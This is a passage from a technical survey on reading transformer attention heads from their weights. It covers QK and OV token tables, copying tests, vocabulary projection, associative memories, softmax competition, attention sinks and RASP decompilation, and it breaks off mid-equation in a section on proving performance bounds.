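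In the three-token example from the previous section, the embedding is the identity matrix. If we also use the identity for the unembedding, the tables are $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ themselves. The 4 in $W_{QK}$ for c attending to a and the 1 in $W_{OV}$ for reading a and writing b combine into the skip-trigram "a … c, then b". On the text a b c, the head puts a weight of 0.965 on a and raises the logit of b by the same amount, while the direct path raises the logit of c by 1. The probability of b after the third token is 0.41, compared with 0.21 without the head. The attention weight that a score of 4 produces depends on the other tokens in the text, because softmax normalises over all their scores.

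In trained models, many skip-trigrams reflect how the tokeniser splits text. A less common word such as "Ralph" is often one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one, as at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier single-token "Ralph" and then predict "alph". Other heads hold world knowledge. For example, "Israel … K, then nes" reflects the name of Israel's parliament, the Knesset.

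The tables are too large to read through. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each has 2.5 billion entries, and a model with 12 heads has 24 tables. Much of this is redundant, since the table of a 64-dimensional head can be stored in factored form with 6.4 million numbers. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a large database. Every entry has a clear meaning and no algorithm remains hidden, but nobody can keep all the entries in mind. Single entries can also mislead. A head may have a zero where we'd expect a large value because another head already attends to that token and does the same job.

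### Errors that two tables force

A skip-trigram involves three tokens, but each table relates only two. The head's contribution to the logit of C is the product of an attention weight, which involves A and B, and an OV entry, which involves A and C, so neither factor involves both B and C.

Suppose one head helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV table must raise both "mind" and "bay" in the column for "keep". As Elhage and colleagues point out, it then also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". In formulas, with $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$ and an attention weight $\alpha$ on "keep", the head's preference for "mind" over "bay" is

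$$\alpha\,\big(M_{\text{mind},\,\text{keep}} - M_{\text{bay},\,\text{keep}}\big) .$$

Changing the current token from "in" to "at" changes $\alpha$, which is never negative. The bracket stays the same, so the preference can grow or shrink but can't reverse. The direct path can partly compensate by favouring "mind" after "in", but it does this whether or not "keep" has occurred. Two heads could separate the phrases, but this would use up a second head.

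Errors of this kind were common in the expanded weights. Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much these errors reduced the model's prediction accuracy, but suggested that the tradeoff is probably good on balance. Still, this was an early case in which someone could trace odd behaviour to a model's weights and explain why it had to occur.

### Testing for copying

In the one-layer models, most heads use much of their capacity for copying. Attending to a token raises that token's logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. The QK table restricts this to places where the token could plausibly come next. A word that has already occurred therefore becomes more likely to be predicted again where it fits, which is a crude way of learning from context.

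To detect copying without reading billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the OV table, $M$. If $Mv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ is a positive real number, then $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens that raises its own logits. An eigenvector usually has positive and negative entries, so it describes two groups of tokens, perhaps singular and plural words, and tokens in each group raise the logits of their own group and lower those of the other. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, so a strong excess of positive eigenvalues is unlikely to arise by chance. As with $W_{OV}$ itself, the nonzero eigenvalues can be computed from a 64 × 64 matrix, here $W_V W_E W_U W_O$. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying, and inspecting the tables gave the same result.

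Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies, however. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, and the OV table

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The eigenvalues of $M$ are 1 and 2, both positive, but the column for a shows that attending to a lowers the logit of a by 1 and raises that of b by 2. This can happen because the eigenvectors, $(3,-2)^T$ and $(1,-1)^T$, point in nearly the same direction. The vector for token a is the small difference between two longer vectors, $(3,-2)^T$ and $2\,(1,-1)^T$. Multiplying by $M$ leaves the first unchanged and doubles the second, which makes the first coordinate of the difference negative.

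The eigenvalues do determine a token's average effect on its own logit, because their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which record these effects. In the example both sums are 3, so the table copies on average even though one of its two tokens lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues also examined the diagonal directly and counted how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. All these measures indicated copying in the same heads, but they did not consider any of them a full definition. In slightly larger models they saw heads that copy the gender, number or tense of a nearby word, which is copying in a reasonable sense even though no particular token is repeated.

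### Token tables in deeper models

A head in layer 15 receives vectors that many earlier layers have changed, so its tables may not be meaningful. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) computed tables for such heads in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, building on the earlier observation that applying the unembedding to the residual stream halfway through a model often gives a sensible list of tokens. If the vector $\hat{x} = W_U x$ is readable in this way, one can rewrite the model's weights to act on $\hat{x}$.

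Their main model was GPT-2, which uses the same weights for embedding and unembedding, so that $W_U = W_E^T$. Let $E'$ be a right inverse of $W_E$, meaning that $W_E E' = \mathrm{Id}$. Then $x = E'^T \hat{x}$, and the attention score becomes

$$s_{ij} = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = \hat{x}_i^T \big(E' W_{QK} E'^T\big)\, \hat{x}_j .$$

This is exact in any layer, apart from biases and normalisation, but it isn't the table from the one-layer model. To get that table, Dar and colleagues replaced the true inverse $E'$ with $W_E^T$. They chose the transpose because people read only the largest entries of a vector with 50,000 coordinates, and an exact inverse can depend on all the small ones. In GPT-2 medium, they took random pairs of vectors, kept only the 1,000 largest coordinates of each projection, and compared the resulting dot products with the originals. The similarity was 0.83 with the transpose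 and 0.10 with the standard pseudo-inverse. When they kept enough coordinates, the pseudo-inverse did better, as expected of an exact inverse.

The largest entries of the OV tables were often recognisable. One head of GPT-2 medium paired fragments of names with whole names, such as "Hug" with "Hughes". Another paired the first letter of a word with its last token, such as "R" with "senal" (arsenal) and "G" with "vernment". But Dar and colleagues chose these heads by hand from the model's 384, so the examples don't show how many heads can be read this way.

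Their other experiments tested whether token coordinates have meaning beyond a single model. They compared versions of BERT that had started from different random weights. In token coordinates, each layer's weights matched those of the same layer in another version, while in the original coordinates the matching looked random. They also used token coordinates to translate the internal vectors of GPT-2 medium into those of a smaller GPT-2 that they had trained to classify film reviews. This worked in 3 of 11 attempts, with about 70% accuracy where guessing gives 50%. These results suggest that token coordinates capture some structure the models share, but not enough to transfer a skill reliably.

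Reading a head's singular directions as tokens takes less computation than building the full table. Each piece $\sigma_k u_k v_k^T$ of $W_{OV}$ reads one list of tokens, ranked by $W_E^T v_k$, and promotes another, ranked by $W_U u_k$. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) used such singular vectors to examine heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B that earlier studies had linked to recalling facts. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) projects the unembedding onto a head's whole subspace instead of choosing individual directions, then looks for the tokens that best represent it. A list of tokens from only one side can't show which input leads to which output, so we need the full table for that.

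### Inferring a head's function from its weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned the reading of OV tables into a measurement. They collected token pairs for 20 relations, such as country and capital, word and antonym, or English word and French translation. For a relation $R$ with a set of pairs $D_R$, a head's score is

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbf{1}\big[\,t \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries in column } s \text{ of } M\,\big] .$$

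For most relations, $k$ was 10, or 25 for the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. A head counted as implementing a relation if its score reached 15%, a threshold chosen partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. The scores can be computed without any text and without running the model.

To check the scores, Elhelo and Geva ran six models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and counted how often each head's actual output promoted the expected token. In Llama-3.1 8B, when the head could attend only to the final position, the correlation with the table scores was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations. With normal attention it often stayed about the same. It was 0.85 in both cases for capitals, but for the last letter of a word it fell from 0.67 to 0.36. The test supports replacing the real internal vector with the embedding. It doesn't show whether tokens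 are the right terms for describing the output, because they read the output through the unembedding too.

Removing heads gives more independent evidence. In Pythia 12B, setting the outputs of the highest-scoring heads for a relation to zero, up to 150 heads in all, had these effects on accuracy:

| Relation | All heads | Without relation heads | Without random heads | Other tasks, before and after |
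|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% → 90% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83% → 79% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91% → 74% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95% → 88% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% → 63% |

"Other tasks" are control tasks that use different relations, tested with and without the same relation heads. The heads for capitals seem quite specific to that relation, whereas removing the heads for comparatives also considerably reduced performance on other tasks. The drops were often smaller in the Llama models, but for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than in both comparisons.

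Checking heads against a fixed list of relations can only reveal relations on that list, so Elhelo and Geva also asked GPT-4o to look for patterns in each head's strongest mappings. Which mappings count as strongest depends heavily on the selection method. Dar and her co-authors took the largest entries of the whole table, which favours tokens with long embedding vectors and can draw most of the list from a few columns. Elhelo and Geva first selected the 30 tokens whose vectors $W_{OV}$ lengthens most relative to their original length, then took the top five outputs for each. In GPT-2 xl, the two selections had an average overlap of only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

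GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. One head, for instance, mapped day to month, month to year and year to decade. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern was present. The share of heads with a pattern was 60% to 96% in middle and upper layers but 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. These patterns concern the OV side, so even for a head with a clear pattern we don't yet know when the model uses it.

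### Why the token reading weakens with depth

In a deeper layer, the vector at each position is the token's embedding plus everything earlier layers have added, $x_j = W_E t_j + y_j$. The attention score then has four parts:

$$s_{ij} = t_i^T W_E^T W_{QK} W_E\, t_j + t_i^T W_E^T W_{QK}\, y_j + y_i^T W_{QK} W_E\, t_j + y_i^T W_{QK}\, y_j .$$

The QK table covers only the part of the attention score that comes from pairing the query token's embedding with the key token's embedding. In the last attention layer of a 24-layer model, 46 earlier attention and MLP layers have already written to the residual stream. Adding the embedding makes 47 terms on each side and 2,209 pairs, of which the table covers one. That pair may contribute more than most, but the table can't be used to check this.

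The vector $y_j$ contains some information about other tokens. If an earlier head has copied the preceding token into position $j$, a later head can attend to $j$ because of that token rather than the one at $j$. The vector also encodes properties that no single token represents, such as whether a noun is the subject of its sentence. Projecting such a property onto the vocabulary gives, at best, a list of loosely related words. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) identifies the main limitation of all vocabulary projection as the assumption that intermediate vectors lie in the same space as the output vocabulary, with the same axes. The architecture does not require this assumption to hold in the middle layers.

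The OV table is also incomplete on its output side, because $W_U W_{OV}$ describes only a head's direct effect on the logits, and later layers also use the head's output. An early head may matter only because it helps later heads decide where to attend, and we then learn little from its direct effect. Reading inputs as tokens is therefore most reliable in early layers, and reading outputs as tokens is most reliable in late layers. Both are exact in a one-layer model. This fits the low share of readable heads in early layers, but the low share in the last layers needs another explanation.

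*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) studies the first layer of GPT-2 small, where the input is known. It analyses that layer's QK matrices, without running the model on any text, to explain how the model starts to join word fragments into words. In a variation that Elhelo and Geva describe, Gould and colleagues (2024) adjust the table's inputs by passing the embeddings through the model's first MLP layer before multiplying by the head's weights. A later section covers a more thorough change, which is to build the tables from learned features instead of tokens.

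### Weight matrices as associative memories

Token tables extract associations from a weight matrix that already exists. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, approached the same relationship from the other side and asked how training puts the associations there. They treat a weight matrix as an associative memory, a sum of outer products of embeddings:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^T .$$

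Here the $u_i$ are input vectors, the $v_j$ are output vectors, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the association between $u_i$ and $v_j$. If the vectors have length one and are nearly perpendicular, then $v_j^T W u_i \approx \alpha_{ij}$. Computing a token table amounts to calculating this product for every pair at once.

Random vectors in many dimensions are close enough to perpendicular for this to work. In $d$ dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors typically has magnitude about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Suppose a matrix with $d = 128$ stores one output for each of 65 tokens, all with strength 1. A correct pair then scores 1 with an error of about 0.06, while a wrong pair typically scores about $\pm 0.14$. The output with the highest score is therefore almost always the right one.

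Training leads to this form without anyone imposing it. For a single matrix $W$ between a fixed embedding and a fixed unembedding, Bietti and colleagues show that the gradient of the usual prediction loss is

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\hat{p}(k \mid z) - p(k \mid z)\big)\, w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^T\Big] ,$$

where $z$ is the input token, $p$ is the true probability that $k$ follows, and $\hat{p}$ is the model's prediction. Gradient descent subtracts this matrix, so each step strengthens the associations that the model underestimates and weakens those that it overestimates. The trained matrix is a weighted sum of outer products plus what remains of its random starting values.

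Their experiments used sequences of characters with statistics from Shakespeare, except that each sequence had a few trigger characters, each always followed by the same randomly chosen character. A model can predict these successors only by finding an earlier occurrence of the trigger and copying what followed, as an induction head does. A two-layer transformer reached over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences and 95% when they varied, while a one-layer model reached about 55%.

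For a simplified version with frozen random embeddings, Bietti and colleagues could write the solution down as three memories. In the notation used here, the one that sets where the second layer attends is

$$W_{QK}^{2} = \sum_{k} w_E(k)\,\big(W_{OV}^{1}\, w_E(k)\big)^T .$$

The query side uses the embedding of the trigger, and the key side uses the same embedding after the first head has moved it one position forward and multiplied it by $W_{OV}^1$. With random weights, the resulting vector is almost perpendicular to the original, so the model can distinguish "this token is k" from "the token before this one was k".

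The ordinary QK table would not show this. $W_E^T W_{QK}^2 W_E$ contains only small random numbers, whereas $W_E^T W_{QK}^2 W_{OV}^1 W_E$ has ones on the diagonal for the trigger tokens and small values elsewhere. The head simply compares tokens, but to see this we have to know which vectors represent tokens at that depth.

Bietti and colleagues checked the hypothesised memories during training by counting how often the correct output had the highest score. The model learned the second layer's output associations first. Only then could it learn where to attend, generally in the second layer before the first. Late in training, when the model also had to predict the other characters, the match became slightly worse, possibly because different matrices had started to contribute to the same computations. Linearity also limits what these memories can store. A matrix that maps $u_i$ to $Wu_i$ and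 $u_j$ to $Wu_j$ must map their sum to $Wu_i + Wu_j$, so it can't store a separate output for the combination. Phrases whose meaning differs from that of their parts would need an MLP or some other nonlinear step.

Later theoretical work also uses simplified settings. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) makes the stronger assumption that different embeddings are exactly perpendicular. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trains a two-layer attention-only model with 32 tokens and 32 positions, and describes its weights using the original token and position embeddings and the remapped copies that each head writes. It is possible to list all the vectors that matter in a model this small. A model with dozens of layers and heads has far more possible remappings, and trained embeddings are not random, since related words tend to have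 similar vectors.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) addresses the gap between random embeddings and real language by analysing training on a natural-language dataset. It uses the leading terms of the gradients to express a transformer's weights as combinations of three mappings derived from the training text: which tokens follow each other, which are interchangeable, and which occur in the same contexts. It then compares these formulas with the weights of toy transformers and real language models. If the formulas are accurate, one could predict some entries in a token table by counting words in the training data.

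The term "associative memory" also has another meaning in this literature. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) applies it to attention as it runs, where the keys and values of the current text form a short-term memory, $\sum_i v_i\, \phi(k_i)^T$, that the model searches with each query. The model rebuilds this memory for every text, whereas the associations in $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ stay fixed after training.

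## What softmax adds to the attention score

A QK table lists the score for any pair of tokens. The bilinear form $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$ involves only one key position, but a head averages values using weights, and softmax computes each weight from the scores of all key positions. Even a complete explanation of one score is therefore not enough to determine how much attention that position receives.

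### How large a score has to be

In the three-token example, c attends to a with a score of 4, and all other scores are 0. On the text a b c, this gives an attention weight of 0.965 on a. If the text instead has 999 copies of b between a and c, the score is still 4, but the softmax denominator now includes 1,000 other keys instead of two, so the attention weight on a falls to $54.6/1{,}054.6 \approx 0.05$. The head then writes very little in direction b, although its weight matrices and the vectors for a and c are unchanged.

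If one key has score $s$ and $n$ others have score 0, its weight is $e^s/(e^s+n)$. Solving for the score that gives a weight $p$,

$$s = \ln n + \ln\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

For a weight of 0.9, the required gap is $\ln(9n)$, which is 2.9 for two other keys, 9.1 for 1,000 and 13.7 for 100,000. Doubling the number of other keys adds 0.69 to the gap. In practice, the other keys' scores vary, and higher scores add more to the softmax denominator. If 1,000 other keys have scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of their exponentials is about 1.65, which raises the required score from 9.1 to 9.6.

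For any set of scores, we can write the weight as

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{ij} - R_{ij})}}, \qquad R_{ij} = \ln \sum_{m \le i,\; m \ne j} e^{s_{im}} ,$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the combined strength of the rivals. A key gets half the attention when its score equals $R_{ij}$. The QK matrix and the two residual stream vectors determine $s_{ij}$, but $R_{ij}$ depends on the rest of the text.

### Parts of a score that cancel

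Adding the same number $\kappa_i$ to every score of one query position multiplies the numerator and the denominator of each weight by $e^{\kappa_i}$, so the pattern stays the same. Only differences between scores matter:

$$\ln \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{im}} = s_{ij} - s_{im} = x_i^T W_{QK}\,(x_j - x_m) .$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a component shared by all the key vectors has no effect on the attention pattern. For example, scores of 104, 100 and 100 give the same pattern as 4, 0 and 0. A list of the largest contributions to the score of 104 could therefore consist almost entirely of terms that also appear in the other two scores and don't affect the pattern.

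Two of the three terms that biases add to a score cancel in this way. Both $x_i^T W_Q^T b_K$ and $b_Q^T b_K$ are the same for every key position, so deleting the key bias $b_K$ would not change any attention pattern. The third term, $b_Q^T W_K\, x_j$, does affect the pattern, because it gives some keys higher scores than others regardless of the query.

Adding a constant to any row of a QK table likewise leaves the attention weights unchanged. Elhage and colleagues warn that entries for different query tokens aren't comparable and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them. Subtracting each row's average removes the arbitrary constant, but this average is taken over the whole vocabulary, which is not the same as averaging over the keys in a particular text.

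Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features (covered in a later section). They acknowledge that this doesn't directly explain the attention pattern, because explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it didn't attend to others. Their method gives the positive and negative contributions at every position, but they had no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory effects.

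### Why confident attention has small gradients

Differentiating softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial s_{im}} = A_{ij}\,(\delta_{jm} - A_{im}) ,$$

where $\delta_{jm}$ is 1 if $j = m$ and 0 otherwise. A weight's sensitivity to its own score is $A_{ij}(1 - A_{ij})$. This is largest, at 0.25, when the weight is one half. It is 0.034 at a weight of 0.965 and falls towards zero as the weight approaches 1, a condition called saturation. Raising a rival's score lowers the weight by $A_{ij}A_{im}$ per unit, which is also tiny if the rival has almost no attention.

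Saturation can mislead analysts who measure importance by gradients or by removing one contribution at a time. Suppose a key has a score of 10, the sum of two contributions of 5, and its two rivals have scores of 0. Its attention weight is 0.9999. Removing either contribution only lowers the weight to 0.987, so neither looks important, but removing both lowers it to 0.333. Multiplying the gradient by the full score of 10 predicts that removing both will change the weight by 0.0009, while the actual change is 0.667. Some methods avoid this problem by working with scores, or with relative attention, a linear stand-in for softmax that a later section explains.

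### Competition and skip-trigrams

A one-layer attention-only transformer cannot be replaced by a list of bigrams and skip-trigrams that each add a fixed amount to the logits, and a small example shows why. Some readers thought it could because Elhage and colleagues describe such a transformer as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models.

Consider a language with only four texts: X C Q T, X D Q F, Y C Q F and Y D Q T. After Q, the next token is T for X with C and for Y with D, and F otherwise. Neither of the first two tokens says anything about the answer without the other. A list of skip-trigrams can only add up a number for the first token, a number for the second, and a constant for Q itself. Let $f$ and $g$ be the amounts by which the first and second tokens favour T over F, and $k$ the constant. To be right on all four texts, the list must satisfy

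$$\begin{aligned} f(X)+g(C)+k &> 0, & f(Y)+g(D)+k &> 0, \\ f(X)+g(D)+k &< 0, & f(Y)+g(C)+k &< 0 . \end{aligned}$$

Adding the two inequalities in the top row gives $f(X)+f(Y)+g(C)+g(D)+2k > 0$. Adding those in the bottom row gives $f(X)+f(Y)+g(C)+g(D)+2k < 0$, so no list can satisfy both rows.

A single attention layer with two heads solves the task. The first head, attending from Q, gives Y a score of 10, C and D a score of 5, and everything else a score of 0. Its OV table raises T in the column for C, raises F in the column for D, and has zeros for X, Y and Q. On X C Q, the weight on C is 0.99 and the head promotes T. On Y C Q, Y takes nearly all the attention, the weight on C falls to 0.007, and the head writes almost nothing. The second head swaps the scores of X and Y, and its table promotes F for C and T for D. Skip-rules with one more token could also solve this task, but for any fixed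 rule length, there is a similar task that a one-layer transformer can solve and the rules can't.

The path expansion is unaffected, since it keeps $A^h$ as the output of softmax. Elhage and colleagues also note that each attention weight technically depends on all the tokens up to the query position, and they call a single attention layer only "mostly" a generalised linear model. But the example counts against their statement that all the parameters are now "contextualized and understandable". The first head's score of 10 for Y switches the head off rather than promoting any token, and one can see this only by comparing it with the score of 5 for C and D. Skip-trigrams still describe what each pair of table entries would do, but predicting the output also requires knowing which pairs' scores enter the same softmax in a given text.

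### Priority, absence and counting

The first head follows a priority rule: attend to Y if it is present, otherwise to C or D. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for viewing what attention heads do across many texts, points out that a head can implement "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by scoring A's keys higher than B's. The margins needed are modest even in long texts. Against 1,000 keys with score 0, B needs a score of 9.1 to get 90% of the attention when A is absent. A needs 11.4 to get 90% when both are present, which leaves 9% for B. Luger and colleagues don't know how often heads use such rules. They had studied only one query and key at a time, which hides competition between keys.

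Some evidence comes from GPT-2 small. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to describe what heads compute as explicit rules. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of every head and used an existing one for the residual stream. For an output feature with encoder vector $u$ and input features with directions $d_k$, the rules depend on two numbers:

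$$\text{value score}(k) = u^T W_V\, d_k, \qquad \text{attention score}(q,k) = d_q^T W_{QK}\, d_k .$$

If key feature $k$ has both a high attention score with query feature $q$ and a high value score, the pair forms a skip-gram rule, in which $k$ followed later by $q$ activates the output feature. For example, one feature in the first layer responds to "If … then". A key feature with a high attention score but a low value score draws attention away from the keys that would activate the output feature. This gives an absence rule, which suppresses the output when that key is present.

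With 24,576 input features, each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues selected the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by their weights or by a gradient on a small amount of text. For 100 random output features per head, they tested how well the rules predicted whether the feature was active. About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well. In higher layers, the fit was generally worse and features needed more rules. The test was fairly lenient because it compared the strongest activations with randomly chosen inactive texts and included few near misses.

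To look for absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took each output feature's best pair of key and query features and searched for a distractor, a key feature with a higher attention score and a negative value score. Most skip-gram features had one. The paper gives the first-layer share as over a quarter in one place and over a third in another, but reports that distractors become more common in higher layers. Distractors don't often matter in ordinary text, since only 5% to 25% of the examples that contained a skip-gram pattern also contained its distractor. When Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text, the output feature became weaker with each copy.

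One such feature normally responds to "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, but not if "twitter" occurs in the text. With "com" as the query, "twitter" has an attention score of 0.097 and "://" has 0.079. The value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, while that of "://" is 0.119. The suppression therefore comes almost entirely from "twitter" drawing attention away from "://", which is nearly impossible to see from the OV matrix alone. The examples that most activate the feature don't show the exception either, because they don't contain "twitter".

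Friedman and colleagues also found a few counting rules, which depend on how often something occurs. For example, one first-layer feature tends to become more active when "games" appears several times. Softmax can count in this way if some attention also goes to a token with a fixed score. Suppose the token at the start of the text has a score of 4 and each copy of "games" has a score of 2. Ignoring all other tokens, one, two and three copies then receive total weights of 0.12, 0.21 and 0.29. Without the start token, the copies would share a total weight of 1 however many there were. Counts can also decide between a rule that promotes a feature and one that suppresses it. Both rules' contributions are divided by the same positive softmax denominator, so the rule with the stronger effect is the one whose sum of exponentiated attention scores times value scores is larger in magnitude.

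### Resting positions

Since the weights must sum to one, a head must attend to some token even when none matches. In the three-token example, changing the last token from c to b made all the scores zero, but the head still wrote 0.333 in direction b. If the text begins with an extra token that has a score of 3 with every query and a value of zero, this unwanted output falls to 0.043. The output when c matches a also falls, from 0.965 to 0.71, but a higher score for the match would restore it.

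Many trained heads put most of their attention on one position, usually the first, whatever the text is about. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token's value vector is close to zero, so the attention it absorbs adds little to the output. A weight of 0.95 on the first token may therefore mean that the head is mostly idle, which is one reason researchers also look at attention patterns weighted by the size of the value vectors.

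The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the sum-to-one constraint as a widely discussed explanation for attention sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) formalises this explanation as a theorem for one task. Each sequence begins with a special token and contains one trigger at a random later position. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the special one at the trigger, and zero at every other position. Ran-Milo proves that a one-layer softmax model whose worst-case error is small enough must put nearly all its attention on the special token at every non-trigger position, with probability as close to 1 as desired.

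The argument relies on $W_{OV}$ being the same for every query. Suppose a position that should output zero gives noticeable weight to an ordinary token $x_h$. For the output to stay near zero, $W_{OV}\,x_h$ must be near zero. (The values of several tokens might also cancel, but the proof rules this out by considering shorter prefixes of the sequence.) At the trigger, however, the head must output an average that includes $x_h$, which it can't do if $W_{OV}$ maps $x_h$ to almost nothing. Positions that should output zero must therefore put nearly all their attention on a token that is never part of the average.

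For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer, at one or more positions. Ran-Milo also shows that attention with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, can solve the task exactly with no weight on the special token. Experiments with trained models agreed with these results, both with one head and with several. The task is artificial, but others had found heads in language models that do something similar. Barbero and colleagues described a head in Gemma 7B in 2025 that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. In 2024, Guo and colleagues had reported a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code but attends to the first token when the text is from Wikipedia.

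This explains why a resting position is useful, but not why it is usually the first token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points to the causal mask, which lets every later position attend to the first token but lets the first token attend only to itself. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) proposes a more detailed mechanism. At later positions, a head averages many value vectors, which reduces the variance in each dimension, just as the average of 100 independent numbers has a hundredth of the variance of one. The first position has only its own value vector, so the variance of its output stays unusually high. This output strongly activates a few MLP neurons, which produce very large numbers in a few dimensions of the residual stream. After normalisation, those dimensions dominate the dot products of queries and keys, so attention concentrates on the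 first token.

To test this account, the same paper replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each weight from its own score alone, and sinks became much weaker during training. The resting-position explanation predicts the same result, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Both could be true, since training could use an outlier that the architecture already provides. Under either explanation, sinks result from softmax, and a different attention function could avoid them.

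### Idealising softmax as selection

Some researchers replace softmax with something simpler to reason about. In RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, a "select" operation marks the key positions that satisfy a condition, such as holding the same token as the query position, and an "aggregate" operation averages the values at the marked positions. Softmax approximates this if every marked key has a large score $\beta$ and every other key has a score of 0. As $\beta$ grows, the $m$ marked keys each approach a weight of $1/m$. With a single marked key and $\beta = 20$, its weight stays above 0.9 for up to about 54 million other keys. If no key satisfies the condition, all the scores are 0 and softmax averages over the whole text, so the approximation needs a default position to attend to when nothing matches.

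A compiler can translate RASP programs into transformer weights, so researchers already know the algorithm each resulting model implements. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses compiled transformers with hard selection throughout. Compiled transformers are useful for checking whether an interpretability method finds the right answer, but they often have more layers than they need, and their weights don't resemble those of trained models.

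*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) converts trained weights into a program in a dialect of RASP that keeps softmax in the aggregate step. The program starts with two variables, the one-hot token and the one-hot position. It represents each first-layer head as four selectors, one for each way of pairing a query variable with a key variable. For example, the selector that pairs a query token with a key position has the score matrix $W_E^T W_{QK} P$, where $P$ is the matrix of position embeddings. The program adds the four scores before applying softmax, so the effect of each score on the attention weights still depends on the other three, as it does in the model.

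Repeating this layer by layer gives a program with exactly the same outputs as a GPT-2-style model, provided each normalisation step can be replaced with a fixed linear map. The program's size grows exponentially with the model's depth. Huang and colleagues therefore removed the parts that made little difference to the output and, where possible, replaced the learned matrices with simple ones, such as "key equals query". They accepted a program if, on at least 90% of inputs, it made the same predictions as the model at every position that mattered.

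Huang and colleagues often recovered short, readable programs from small models that worked on texts longer than those in training. One program finds the most frequent token by giving all positions equal weight, so that the average of the one-hot vectors is a histogram of the tokens. Others copy with an induction mechanism or count open brackets. The method did not succeed on models that failed on longer texts, and they suggest that these models rely on more entangled mechanisms. But the linear replacement for normalisation also tends to hold in the models that generalise, so the failures may partly reflect the method. All the models were small and trained on formal tasks, and a program can meet the 90% criterion while missing one input in ten.

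A theorem in the same paper formalises the link between softmax and counting. If every entry of the score matrices is either minus infinity or the logarithm of a positive rational number, its exponential is zero or a positive rational, and each weight is a ratio of weighted counts. Programs with such scores, with rounding and without position variables, compute exactly the same functions as an existing RASP dialect limited to counting and comparing.

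### Proving bounds that hold for every input

Another approach keeps the trained softmax and proves how badly it can go wrong. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer, one-head transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. The attention score hardly depends on the query and rises by 1.236 on average when the key number increases by 1, so each number gets about 3.44 times as much attention as the next smaller one. The largest number gets an attention weight of only 0.53 when the other three numbers are all one below it, and 0.93 when they are all three below it. A weight of 0.53 can still be enough, because the head only has to promote the largest number more than any other.

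The most direct proof of a model's accuracy runs it on all 16.8 million sequences. Gross and colleagues found a shorter proof using the convexity of softmax. To see the idea, ignore the small contributions from position and fix the largest number and the last one, which is the query. Let $g_j$ be the amount by which key position $j$ would favour some wrong answer over the right one if it had all the attention, including the direct path's preference. The model rejects that wrong answer if

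$$\sum_j e^{s_j}\, g_j < 0 ,$$

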